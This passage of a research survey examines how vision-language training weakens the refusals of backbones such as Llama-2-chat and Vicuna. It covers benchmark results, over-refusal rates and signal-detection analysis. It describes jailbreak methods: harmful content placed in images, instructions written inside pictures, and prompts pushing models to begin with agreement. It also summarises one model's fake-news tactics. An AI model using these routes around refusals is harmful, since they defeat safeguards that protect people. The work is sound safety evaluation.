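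Later work found a similar gap in other models. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that average refusals in four open models fell by 31.61% when equivalent combinations of text and image replaced text-only requests. LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the unsafe requests in the combined form. Two other language models compared the two forms of each unsafe request and classified the intent as the same in 97% and 98% of cases, which suggests that the drop did not occur simply because the combined requests were less explicit.

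### Inputs that refusal training never covered

The usual explanation is that a backbone learns refusal from text but receives images as vectors unlike those of any text in that training. The adapter learns to make these vectors useful for describing pictures and answering questions about them. This training does not require a harmful image to produce the same internal state as a harmful sentence, so the model may understand the content without refusing it.

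Gong and colleagues found signs of this inside MiniGPT-4. They compared the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless questions on three topics. The two groups were clearly separate when the questions came as text but overlapped when the content came through an image.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested the broader idea that any image can move the model away from the states in which it learned to refuse. They studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, ShareGPT4V, all built on Vicuna. These designs do not keep the language model frozen, but the researchers compared different inputs to the same finished model, so training cannot explain the differences.

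Their main test set has 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model doesn't need in order to answer. They tested each request with the original image, with a blank image, with a noisy version of the original, with a written caption in place of the image, and on its own. A Llama 3.1 model judged whether each answer was safe, and the table gives the share it judged unsafe.

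| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and noisy image | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and original image | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

The harmful request was always in the text, so the models did not need to recognise harm in a picture. A blank image had almost as much effect as a real one, but a caption had little effect even though it conveys much of the image's content. The gap between requests with and without images was smaller on a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the requests alone and 21.5% with the original images.

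Liu, Shang and colleagues then looked at the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. They plotted, in two dimensions, the final layer's hidden state for the last token of each input. Inputs with an image formed a separate group from inputs without one, whatever the image showed.

A separate group might only mean that the model registers the presence of an image, so they also tried to reverse the shift. Their correction is:

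h* = h + α(h_text − h_image)

Here h is the hidden state for the original request and image, h_text is the state for the request alone, and h_image is the state for the request with a meaningless image. The number α sets the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets points from the states with images towards those with text alone. Computing a separate correction for each request cut unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the rate for text alone, without changing the model's weights.

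This is better evidence than the plot, because it suggests that the model could still refuse but the shift was suppressing that ability. The correction also lowered scores only slightly on two tests of ordinary usefulness, from 79.2 to 77.3 and from 68.0 to 66.1. But those tests consist of ordinary questions about pictures and science, so we can't tell from them whether the correction restored the model's ability to recognise harm or just lowered its threshold for refusing.

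Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made refusals stricter more often than looser, so adding an image doesn't simply weaken refusals. Moving a model away from its usual text states may shift its refusal threshold in either direction, depending on the model.

Frozen models show more clearly what image vectors can do, because nothing else about the language model has changed. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector in GLM-5.2. This measure is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It starts at 0.02, rises to 0.46 by the twelfth layer and reaches 0.91 near the end of the model. But the adapter's output already distinguishes the main object in a picture from its background, so the model can have information about what an image contains well before it represents that information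 the way it represents text.

Their adapter also changed how the frozen model behaved. After they trained the adapter on example answers with no reasoning, GLM-5.2 tended to skip its usual reasoning when it received an image. Training the adapter further on maths problems shown as images brought the reasoning back. They didn't test whether refusals can be turned off and on in the same way, but the result makes it plausible that an adapter trained only on helpful answers could make a frozen backbone less likely to refuse.

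More recent vision-language models often refuse harmful content in images, so the gap isn't inevitable. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* covers ten models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% when a harmful picture came with a neutral question, and from 61.7% to 100% on a form of image-borne harm closer to the one Gong and colleagues used. The models still seem to handle text and images differently. Five directions in a model's internal representations were enough to capture its safety behaviour on text, while images required at least 50.

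## Llama-2-chat and Vicuna put through the same training

Most builders train the language model, which can change its refusals, so testing whether a stricter backbone helps requires an experiment. The ideal experiment would give the same vision-language training to two backbones that refuse at clearly different rates, and measure each one before and after. Lee and colleagues came closest to this when they converted Llama-2-chat 7B and Vicuna v1.5 7B with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and tested both backbones and both finished models on harmful requests.

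### Training on filtered data

Lee and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5's two training stages and made a single pass over the instruction data. The conversion took about six hours on four H100 processors. They also converted Tulu 2 7B this way, mainly as a starting point for experiments with added safety training.

A converted model may refuse less because the image-text data contained harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tried to rule this out by filtering the data first. They ran the questions and answers through Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, and the pictures through a detector of unsafe images, then dropped any example that either one flagged. They also used Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the finished models' answers, so the filtered data should have contained almost nothing that it would classify as unsafe. Any loss of safety would then most likely come from training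 on ordinary questions about ordinary pictures.

### The requests and the judge

Two of the test sets contain only text. SORRY-Bench consists mostly of direct unsafe requests. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics that real users have tried, such as elaborate role-play.

Three more test sets combine text with images. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) covers 13 topics, from illegal activity to health advice, and moves the harmful subject of each question into a picture. FigStep writes harmful instructions inside the image. SIUO pairs a harmless image with a harmless question that together invite an unsafe answer. For example, the question may ask how to do something that is dangerous only in the place the picture shows.

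Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to check each answer, together with its request, against 14 categories of harm. The attack success rate is the share of answers it placed in at least one category. To measure over-refusal, they counted refusals on the harmless half of XSTest, which includes questions such as "How to kill the python process?"

The harm results therefore don't measure refusal rates, and the two can differ widely even in current models. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests, but the attack success rate on those requests was only 2.7%. For Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, the closest available substitute for retention is the share of safe answers after conversion divided by the share before it.

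The judge can also undercount successful attacks. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) describes an early trial of Llama Guard 3 on LLaVA models that produced lower attack success rates because the judge did not classify some sensitive topics as harmful, even when the model had not refused.

### Both models lost about half of their safe answers

| Model | Unsafe answers, text only | Unsafe answers, with images | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
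|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B after conversion | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 11.6% | – | 27.3% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B after conversion | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B | not reported | – | not reported |
| Tulu 2 7B after conversion | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |

On written requests, Llama-2-chat's rate of safe answers fell from 89.6% to 45.6%, so it kept about 51% of them, while Vicuna's fell from 88.4% to 41.3%, so it kept about 47%. Llama-2-chat had deliberate safety training, but its final rate was only about four points higher than Vicuna's.

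The averages combine two text sets with very different results. Lee and colleagues report separate results for Llama-2-chat, whose unsafe answers rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak. It therefore kept 79% of its safe answers to SORRY-Bench's mostly direct requests but only 47% of those to WildJailbreak's disguised ones. The converted model's average unsafe rate, 54.4%, is much closer to its WildJailbreak rate, which implies that about 88% of the requests came from WildJailbreak. Weighting the two sets equally would have given 42.2%. Lee and colleagues give no separate figures for Vicuna.

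The loss doesn't seem to reflect general damage to the language model. Across seven text benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other languages, Llama-2-chat averaged 51.4% both before and after conversion. The stricter backbone also did no worse on images, since the converted Llama-2-chat averaged 64.3% on three tests of image understanding and the converted Vicuna 61.1%.

With images, all three converted models failed on more than 95% of requests. Tulu 2 did slightly better than the other two, though it had done worst on text. Rates this close to 100% leave almost no room for backbones to differ, and a measure that produced lower rates might have revealed a difference. The rates may also be somewhat inflated, since in *MM-SafetyBench*'s own evaluation, a LLaVA model built on Vicuna 7B failed on an average of 77.3% of prompts in a reduced version of the set.

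### What happened to over-refusal

The two backbones differed far more on harmless questions. Before conversion, Llama-2-chat refused 68.0% of the XSTest questions and Vicuna refused 27.3%. After conversion, Llama-2-chat's rate was 19.6%, a drop of more than two thirds. Vicuna's rate barely changed, at 25.3%, and was now slightly higher than Llama-2-chat's.

Llama-2-chat and Vicuna started out very different but produced similar results after the same training, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the image-text data overwrites a backbone's earlier behavior.

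It also suggests that Llama-2-chat refused fewer harmful requests for some reason other than forgetting what is harmful. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of refusals in requests about political and institutional power, notes that in earlier tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. Llama-2-chat's change fits this pattern, since it became more willing to answer both.

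The signal-detection formulas allow a rough check, if one treats every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal:

| | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.79 | 0.75 | −0.86 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 1.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.44 |

By this calculation, almost all of Llama-2-chat's change was in its refusal threshold. Vicuna's threshold rose too, but the model also lost most of its ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

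The result for Vicuna is doubtful, though, because most of the harmful requests are disguised, while the harmless XSTest questions are short and plain. A model that still refused plain questions containing alarming words, but had begun to comply with disguised harmful requests, would produce the same numbers. Zong and colleagues' phrase-matching results for XSTest's plain harmful questions suggest this explanation, since the loss from Vicuna 13B to LLaVA-1.5 was much smaller than the one Lee and colleagues measured at 7B.

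### Two backbones that started almost level

Llama-2-chat and Vicuna started only 1.2 points apart on the harm measure, too close to test whether stronger alignment in the backbone helps. Both models changed a great deal in training, which rules out the idea that a vision-language model simply inherits its backbone's refusals. But the harm figures can't show whether training removed the same share of safe answers from each backbone or overwrote their refusals completely, because the models would have finished close together in either case.

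The near-tie is surprising because Vicuna was much more lenient than Llama-2-chat in Xie and colleagues' SORRY-Bench results. Vicuna's overall rate here was only 11.6%, even though WildJailbreak dominates the average and jailbreaks might be expected to widen the gap, as Zong and colleagues' instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase did.

Perhaps Llama Guard 3 passed many answers that another judge would have failed, or Vicuna's replies to long, disguised requests were too confused to be harmful. The system prompts, which Lee and colleagues do not describe, may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a difference in strictness that is clear in other tests seems not to have shown up in this measure. If Vicuna was less strict before the training, it lost less strictness than the table suggests.

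Tulu 2 offers a better comparison of how safe different backbones are after conversion. Once converted, it gave unsafe answers about ten percentage points more often than Llama-2-chat on both text sets (36.9% against 26.2% on SORRY-Bench, and 68.3% against 58.1% on WildJailbreak). The original Tulu 2 had also produced more toxic text than the original Llama-2-chat in Ivison and colleagues' tests, so it was probably the more lenient backbone. If so, the ten-point gap suggests that some of Llama-2-chat's alignment survived conversion.

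The missing figure for the Tulu 2 backbone makes this hard to confirm. If Tulu 2 kept 51% of its safe answers, as Llama-2-chat did, its rate of unsafe answers before conversion must have been about 31%. If that rate was instead near 10%, like the other two, Tulu 2 kept only 39% of its safe answers. In the first case, Llama-2-chat was safer after conversion because it was safer before. In the second, vision-language training did more damage to Tulu 2, perhaps because refusals learned from copied conversations are more fragile. Running the original Tulu 2 on the same requests would distinguish the two cases without any training.

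Each comparison also uses only one training run per backbone, at one size. The text sets appear to contain nearly 4,000 requests in total, so chance in the selection of requests probably doesn't explain even the four-point gap between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. But retraining the same backbone with the data in a different order could also change the result, and nobody has measured by how much. All three backbones descend from Llama 2, and Lee and colleagues list their focus on that architecture as a limitation.

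### Rows that match too closely

Lee and colleagues also tested the public version of LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on Vicuna v1.5. It scored the same as the Vicuna model in the controlled comparison on all four reported averages: 58.7% for text, 97.3% for images, 25.3% for over-refusal and 61.1% for image understanding. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to match so exactly, particularly if only one used filtered data.

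The most likely explanation is that both rows describe the same model. If that model is the public one, Vicuna's training included the examples that Lee and colleagues filtered out for Llama-2-chat. The difference in data probably wouldn't change the main result, since Llama-2-chat lost about half its safe answers even on filtered data. But it could explain part of the four-point gap, because Llama-2-chat would have had the cleaner data.

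Another oddity affecting the same gap is that two sets of results differ for what should be the same Llama-2-chat model. The main results give 54.4% unsafe answers to text, 96.2% with images, and 19.6% over-refusal. In an appendix experiment on freezing some of the model's layers, the comparison row for ordinary training gives 58.6%, 97.3%, and 25.1%. These three appendix figures are all within 0.2 points of Vicuna's, but the image-understanding score in that row, 64.3%, still matches Llama-2-chat's.

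This could be a copying error. The appendix may instead report a second run of Llama-2-chat, or a second evaluation under slightly different conditions. In that case, Llama-2-chat and Vicuna were nearly equal, at 58.6% and 58.7%, and the stricter backbone had no advantage.

There are signs that the evaluation of harmless questions did change. The main text describes counting refusals by keyword, while the appendix describes asking GPT-4 whether each answer was a refusal. Also, every over-refusal rate in the main results, including Llama-2-chat's 68.0% and 19.6%, is a multiple of 0.4%, as it must be for one full pass through XSTest's 250 harmless questions. Vicuna's 27.3% and 25.3% are not, though a few missing answers or an average over several runs would explain this. Still, a change in scoring is unlikely to create or remove a gap of 41 points, so the convergence is probably real. The finding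 that Llama-2-chat ended up below Vicuna is much less secure.

### Smaller losses on other tests

Other researchers have found that refusals of written requests survive much better. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 harmful images, such as images of guns, knives and pornography, and had a model caption each one. They then gave vision-language models and their backbones the harmful content as text, asked them to describe it, and used Llama 2 7B to judge whether each response was toxic.

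Averaged over Xu and colleagues' seven subjects, Mistral 7B Instruct avoided a toxic response 33.8% of the time, and LLaVA-1.6 built on it did so 33.0% of the time. InstructBLIP differed by a similar 0.8 points from the Vicuna backbone they paired it with. Training cannot have caused that gap, because InstructBLIP's language model stays frozen, and the change in the Mistral model was no larger. When the same content was presented as images, both vision-language models avoided a toxic response less than 2% of the time.

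Describing a caption about a knife is a much milder request than most of those in SORRY-Bench, and the backbones already complied with most of the caption requests before vision-language training. The result is therefore weak evidence about refusals of serious requests, but it does show that vision-language training does not necessarily lower every kind of refusal.

The type of request may explain much of the disagreement. Llama-2-chat kept far more of its safe answers on SORRY-Bench than on WildJailbreak. In Liu, Shang and colleagues' text-only tests, the public LLaVA-1.5 7B also did worse on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests. Both rates in those tests are far below the 58.7% that Lee and colleagues report for the same model, so the particular jailbreaks or the judge must also matter.

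### Newer backbones

No published study seems to have put Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or Llama 3 chat models through the same training and measured their refusals before and after. The closest recent experiment, in *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), measured ability instead. The researchers built vision-language models on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with the same image encoder, data and training method. They criticise most earlier comparisons of backbones for changing several of these at once.

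Replacing a Llama 1 backbone with Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 68.4% on a set of science questions but raised it from 61.8% to 65.6% on questions about everyday scenes. The Llama 3.1 model also tended to get right the scene questions that the two older models got wrong, and vice versa. The converted Llama-2-chat and Vicuna may likewise refuse quite different requests from each other, but Lee and colleagues report only totals.

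A few studies compare refusals in finished models from the same family. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) pairs harmful requests with internet memes and covers several versions of LLaVA:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 on Vicuna 7B | 11.3% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 on Mistral 7B | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 on Vicuna 13B | 20.4% | 55.1% |

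The Mistral version refused more often than the Vicuna version of the same size, but it also gave harmful answers slightly more often. Both rates could be higher because fewer of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, such as vague or irrelevant text. Which backbone looks safer therefore depends on whether one compares refusals or harmful answers. Moving from the 7B to the 13B Vicuna improved both rates, and by more than the change of backbone did. The study has no results for the backbones on their own, so it can't show whether they differed to begin with.

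Lee and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT 8B, which is built on Llama 3, alongside the public LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna. LLaVA-NeXT gave unsafe answers to 55.8% of the written requests and 90.5% of those with images, compared with 58.7% and 97.3% for LLaVA-1.5. It also refused fewer harmless questions, 13.9% against 25.3%. The Llama 3 backbone had been clearly stricter than Vicuna on SORRY-Bench, so the small gap on written requests looks like another case of convergence. However, LLaVA-NeXT also uses different training data and handles images differently, and either change could have affected the result.

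In an earlier comparison, *MM-SafetyBench* tested LLaVA on Vicuna 7B against LLaVA-Phi, which uses the smaller, 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. Attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time on average against LLaVA and 66.7% against LLaVA-Phi. The gap was widest on topics such as economic harm, where the rates were 58.3% and 25.0%, while both models failed on every prompt about financial advice, health and government decisions. Each topic had only about a dozen prompts, so the topic-level rates are imprecise. *MM-SafetyBench* attributes the difference to the larger model's greater ability to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Because the backbones also differed in size, alignment may have had little to do with the result.

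Recently released models can refuse far more often than any of these. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful written requests and only 3.5% of harmless ones. But Alibaba chose the backbone, the image-text data and the later training together, so this result doesn't show how much the backbone contributed.

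## Released models compared with their backbones

Most released vision-language models did not come from controlled experiments. Their developers chose the backbone, training method and data together, so if two models keep different shares of their backbones' refusals, the backbone is only one possible reason. Comparing a released model with its own backbone can still show what share of the backbone's refusals it lost.

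Zong and colleagues provide the most useful text-only comparisons. They tested LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and 13B, both built on Vicuna v1.5, and MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama-2-chat 7B. MiniGPT-v2 is the successor to MiniGPT-4, but its developers trained the language model with LoRA instead of keeping it frozen.

### Two tests, two rankings

On AdvBench's blatantly harmful instructions, Vicuna 7B refused 96.7%, and LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on it, refused 93.6%, or 97% of its backbone's rate. Llama-2-chat refused all of them, and MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, refused 81.0%. The drop in percentage points was about six times as large for MiniGPT-v2, so it refused less often than LLaVA-1.5 despite having the stricter backbone.

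The ranking is reversed on XSTest's 200 harmful questions. LLaVA-1.5 refused 73.5% of them, compared with 90.5% for its backbone, Vicuna 7B, so it retained 81% of the backbone's refusal rate. MiniGPT-v2 refused 83.5%, compared with 97.0% for Llama-2-chat, and retained 86%. Its refusal rate was also ten percentage points higher than LLaVA-1.5's.

Vicuna 13B kept a larger share of its refusals than either 7B backbone on both tests. It kept 98% on AdvBench, where its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 97.9%, and 95% on XSTest (94.5% to 90.0%). The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 share a recipe, so comparing them is the cleanest comparison here, but it shows the effect of backbone size, not of how the backbone was trained to refuse.

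The AdvBench ranking is much more reliable than the XSTest ranking. AdvBench has about 500 requests, and the 16-point gap in retention is far too large to be chance. On XSTest the gap is five points, and with 200 questions, each retention figure is uncertain by more than that. MiniGPT-v2's higher final refusal rate on XSTest is probably real, but the evidence that Llama-2-chat kept a larger share of its refusals there is weak.

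Zong and colleagues also had Llama Guard judge the answers, and the two models again ranked in opposite order on the two benchmarks. On AdvBench, Vicuna 7B kept 95% of its safe answers and Llama-2-chat kept 89%, while on XSTest Vicuna kept 90% and Llama-2-chat kept 95%. A quirk in the list of refusal phrases therefore can't explain the disagreement, but chance still could, because Llama Guard judged the same answers.

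### What differed besides the backbone

LLaVA-1.5's developers updated every weight in the language model, whereas MiniGPT-v2's developers trained small added matrices (LoRA). The LLaVA-1.5 models that Zong and colleagues tested lost more refusals with LoRA than with full training, even though LoRA is the lighter method. Some of Llama-2-chat's loss of refusals in MiniGPT-v2 could therefore come from the training method.

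The training data also differed. LLaVA-1.5's training set includes ShareGPT conversations, in which ChatGPT sometimes declines requests, so the model may have been trained on some refusals. MiniGPT-v2's set includes Unnatural Instructions, a collection of machine-written tasks with answers. AdvBench consists mostly of commands, such as an instruction to write a fake product review, while XSTest consists of questions. Training on many commands that always get a direct answer might weaken refusals of commands before refusals of questions. That would fit MiniGPT-v2's poor result on AdvBench, but nobody has tested this guess.

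System prompts are another possible cause. If Llama-2-chat ran with Meta's safety prompt and MiniGPT-v2 did not, some of the apparent loss comes from that difference rather than from training. Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 are probably better matched, because they normally use the same short prompt describing a helpful, polite assistant.

General damage to the language model doesn't seem to explain the pattern. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 36.5%, 12 points below its backbone, Vicuna 7B (48.6%). MiniGPT-v2 scored 41.4%, 4 points below its backbone, Llama-2-chat (45.3%). LLaVA-1.5 lost more measured knowledge than MiniGPT-v2 but kept more of its AdvBench refusals. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-chat lost about half its safe answers without losing any general ability.

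### The threshold rose in every pair

XSTest includes harmless questions that sound risky, so its results can separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the refusal threshold. Zong and colleagues did not calculate d' or c, so the values below come from applying the formulas given earlier to their published rates.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
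| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 94.5% | 24.8% | 2.28 | −0.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 90.0% | 14.8% | 2.33 | −0.12 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 97.0% | 31.6% | 2.36 | −0.70 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.5% | 11.2% | 2.19 | 0.12 |

In all three pairs, the vision-language model refused fewer questions of both kinds, and d' barely changed. The threshold rose by 0.70 for Vicuna 7B, 0.34 for Vicuna 13B and 0.82 for Llama-2-chat, which is too much to be chance. With this many questions, though, a change in d' of up to about 0.4 could go undetected, so a modest loss of sensitivity is possible.

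The rises for Vicuna 7B and Llama-2-chat are too close to tell apart. On this test, Llama-2-chat ended up refusing more harmful questions mainly because it started out stricter, not because it resisted the shift better. Most of its extra caution about harmless questions also disappeared. MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-chat, refused 11.2% of them, while LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on Vicuna 7B, refused 8.8%.

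LLaVA-1.5 7B separates harmful from harmless questions as well as Vicuna does when both kinds come from XSTest. The large drop in Vicuna's d' implied by Lee and colleagues' figures therefore probably reflects weakness against disguised requests.

If the main change is in the threshold, an instruction might undo much of it. *MM-SafetyBench* tested this by adding one sentence before each request, telling the model to refuse anything unsafe, harmful or malicious and to explain why. LLaVA-1.5 7B's failure rate on a set of image-based attacks fell from 77.3% to 15.7%. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many of those the model would also have refused.

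### Adding a push to comply

Zong and colleagues also tested the vision-language models on the version of AdvBench that tells a model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The refusal rate fell from 30.6% for Vicuna 7B to 21.7% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 50.2% for Vicuna 13B to 25.8% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, and from 92.5% for Llama-2-chat to 77.5% for MiniGPT-v2.

From Vicuna 13B to LLaVA-1.5 13B, the refusal rate fell by less than 2 points on plain requests and by 24 points with the added instruction. Converted to standard deviations with the z function from the signal-detection formulas, these drops are nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.66. For the 7B pair, the drops are 0.32 and 0.27. This suggests that vision-language training weakened refusal by a similar amount in both conditions, rather than making the model especially weak against jailbreaks.

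The underlying shift may be about the same in both tests but harder to see with the plain requests, because they are so easy to refuse. The 13B figures for plain requests are based on only a handful of failures, so the match may be partly due to chance, but it also appears at 7B.

MiniGPT-v2 does not fit this account. With the added instruction, its drop from Llama-2-chat is 0.68, similar to that of the larger Vicuna. On plain requests, the drop is at least 2.2, even after the standard correction for a rate of 100%. If its threshold had shifted by the amount measured on XSTest, MiniGPT-v2 would have refused about 99% of plain AdvBench requests, but it refused only 81%.

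The added instruction also made little difference to MiniGPT-v2, raising its failures from 19.0% to 22.5%, whereas LLaVA-1.5 7B's rose from 6.5% to 78.3%. Perhaps MiniGPT-v2 answers about a fifth of these requests for a reason unrelated to how forcefully the user asks, such as a mismatch in the prompt or a tendency to answer commands. Some of the failures may also be harmless. Without the instruction, Llama Guard classed 12.5% of the responses as unsafe, so at least a third of those without a refusal phrase passed its check. The AdvBench ranking depends on this one unusual result, so it is poor evidence that strict backbones lose more refusals.

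The final rates under pressure favour Llama-2-chat far more clearly. MiniGPT-v2 refused 77.5% of the requests and LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 21.7%, a gap of 56 points between two models of the same size. The gap is larger when Llama Guard judges the answers, as it rated 85.0% of MiniGPT-v2's answers safe and 18.9% of LLaVA's. This is the strongest sign in these comparisons that a backbone's alignment can survive vision-language training. However, the models also differ in training recipe, and a model that follows text instructions less closely may ignore the request to start with an agreeable phrase.

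Llama Guard's figures also show that high retention can mislead when the backbone gave few safe answers to begin with. Llama Guard classified 19.0% of Vicuna 7B's answers to these requests as safe and 18.9% of LLaVA-1.5's, a retention of 99%, compared with only 88% for Llama-2-chat.

MiniGPT-v2's advantage did not extend to requests with images. Zong and colleagues built a test that pairs harmless pictures with unsafe instructions, such as a request for personal details about the people shown. LLaVA-1.5 7B failed on 87.5% of these and MiniGPT-v2, which has a different backbone, failed on 88.2%. CogVLM failed on 68.5%, although it uses the same Vicuna v1.5 7B backbone as LLaVA-1.5.

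### Three pairs judged by hand

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 13B with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They chose five questions on each of eight topics, including fraud, illegal activity and privacy. They asked each question plainly, then once after each of four jailbreak openings that had worked on ChatGPT. Each vision-language model received the resulting 40 plain and 160 jailbreak requests twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a blank one.

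Each vision-language model gave more harmful answers than the language model paired with it. LLaVA-1.5's share of harmful answers was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on plain questions and 27.5 points higher with the jailbreak openings. The Qwen and InternLM pairs gave fewer harmful answers overall than LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna.

One question was how to effectively create and spread fake news that incites violence. Vicuna declined and suggested looking for reliable sources. LLaVA-1.5 answered with a numbered list that recommended sensational headlines, emotional appeals and automated accounts. Both models complied when a jailbreak opening preceded the question.

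The results for the Vicuna pair resemble those of Zong and colleagues, who found that refusal rates in their 13B pair fell by 2 to 5 points on plain requests and by 24 with the instruction to agree. Because the two groups used different requests and judged answers differently, their agreement makes this the best-supported pattern for any released model. It also fits the idea that jailbreaks reveal a shift that is hard to detect with easy requests.

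The 6-point gap is weak evidence on its own because it amounts to two or three questions out of 40. The choice of topics may have kept it small. Three of the eight topics are political campaigning, government decisions and professional advice, and *MM-SafetyBench* found that LLaVA-1.5 13B failed on at least 85% of text-only requests on similar topics. If Vicuna also answers most questions on these three topics, the two models can't differ much on them.

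The images may have widened the gap. LLaVA-1.5 always received an image and Vicuna never did, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of an image. Liu, Shang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of safety in vision-language models to the image input. Relevant images led to more harmful answers than blank ones on plain questions, but blank images led to more when the prompt began with a jailbreak. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak opening is a stronger signal than anything in the image.

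The other two pairs provide weaker evidence about training. Qwen-Chat is not the parent checkpoint of Qwen-VL-Chat. For InternLM-XComposer2, Pantazopoulos and colleagues list the backbone as InternLM2-Chat in one place and InternLM in another, so the exact parent is unclear. The results still support their warning to developers and users that a chat model's safety is a poor guide to the safety of a vision-language model from the same family.

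### Newer models with no "before" measurement

There seem to be no published before-and-after refusal rates for released models built on recent Qwen or Llama 3 chat backbones. Several studies have tested the finished models, however. Lee and colleagues put three of them through the same tests as their own conversions:

| Model | Backbone | Unsafe answers, text only | Unsafe answers, with images | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
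|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | Llama 3 8B | 55.8% | 90.5% | 13.9% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2 7B | 56.1% | 91.7% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3-Vision | Phi-3 Mini | 85.5% | 97.7% | 4.4% |

The Llama 3 and Qwen2 models score almost the same on every measure. Their backbones may have been equally safe, or training may have narrowed a difference between them. It's impossible to tell which from the finished models alone. For example, MiniCPM-V's retention would be 49% if Qwen2 had given safe answers to 90% of the written requests, but 73% if Qwen2 had done so for only 60%.

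Phi-3-Vision looks far worse than LLaVA-NeXT and MiniCPM-V, and much of the difference comes from its higher threshold for refusing. It rarely declines any request, harmful or not. When safe answers are counted as refusals, its threshold (c) is 1.38, compared with 0.62 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.66 for MiniCPM-V. Its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones (d') is also lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.94 and 1.02. These results don't show that vision-language training removed its refusals, because its backbone, Phi-3 Mini, was not given the same test. Microsoft's later Phi-4-Multimodal, which keeps its backbone's weights frozen, performed very similarly to its backbone on written requests.

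LLaVA failed less often on *MM-SafetyBench*'s image-based attacks with Phi-2 as its backbone than with Vicuna 7B, but Phi-2 is also smaller, which complicates the comparison. *MM-SafetyBench* describes both backbones as safety-aligned, which overstates Vicuna's alignment, since Vicuna only copied ChatGPT's refusals.

Other results make it hard to correct for size, because its effect changes direction from one study to another:

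- On *MM-SafetyBench*'s text-only requests, the larger LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse. Averaged over the eight topics that do not involve politics or professional advice, the 13B model failed on 15.6% and the 7B model on 11.4%.
- On the plain requests used by Zong and colleagues, the 13B model refused more often than the 7B model.
- On the meme-based requests in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, refusals by Qwen2.5-VL rose from 17.5% at 3B to 39.1% at 7B and 79.5% at 32B.

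The choice of metric may explain some of this. A larger model can write more useful answers to the harmful requests it accepts, which raises a failure rate based on harmful content. It may also recognise more requests as harmful, which raises a refusal rate. Whatever the cause, evaluators cannot correct for backbone size by assuming that smaller backbones are safer or more dangerous.

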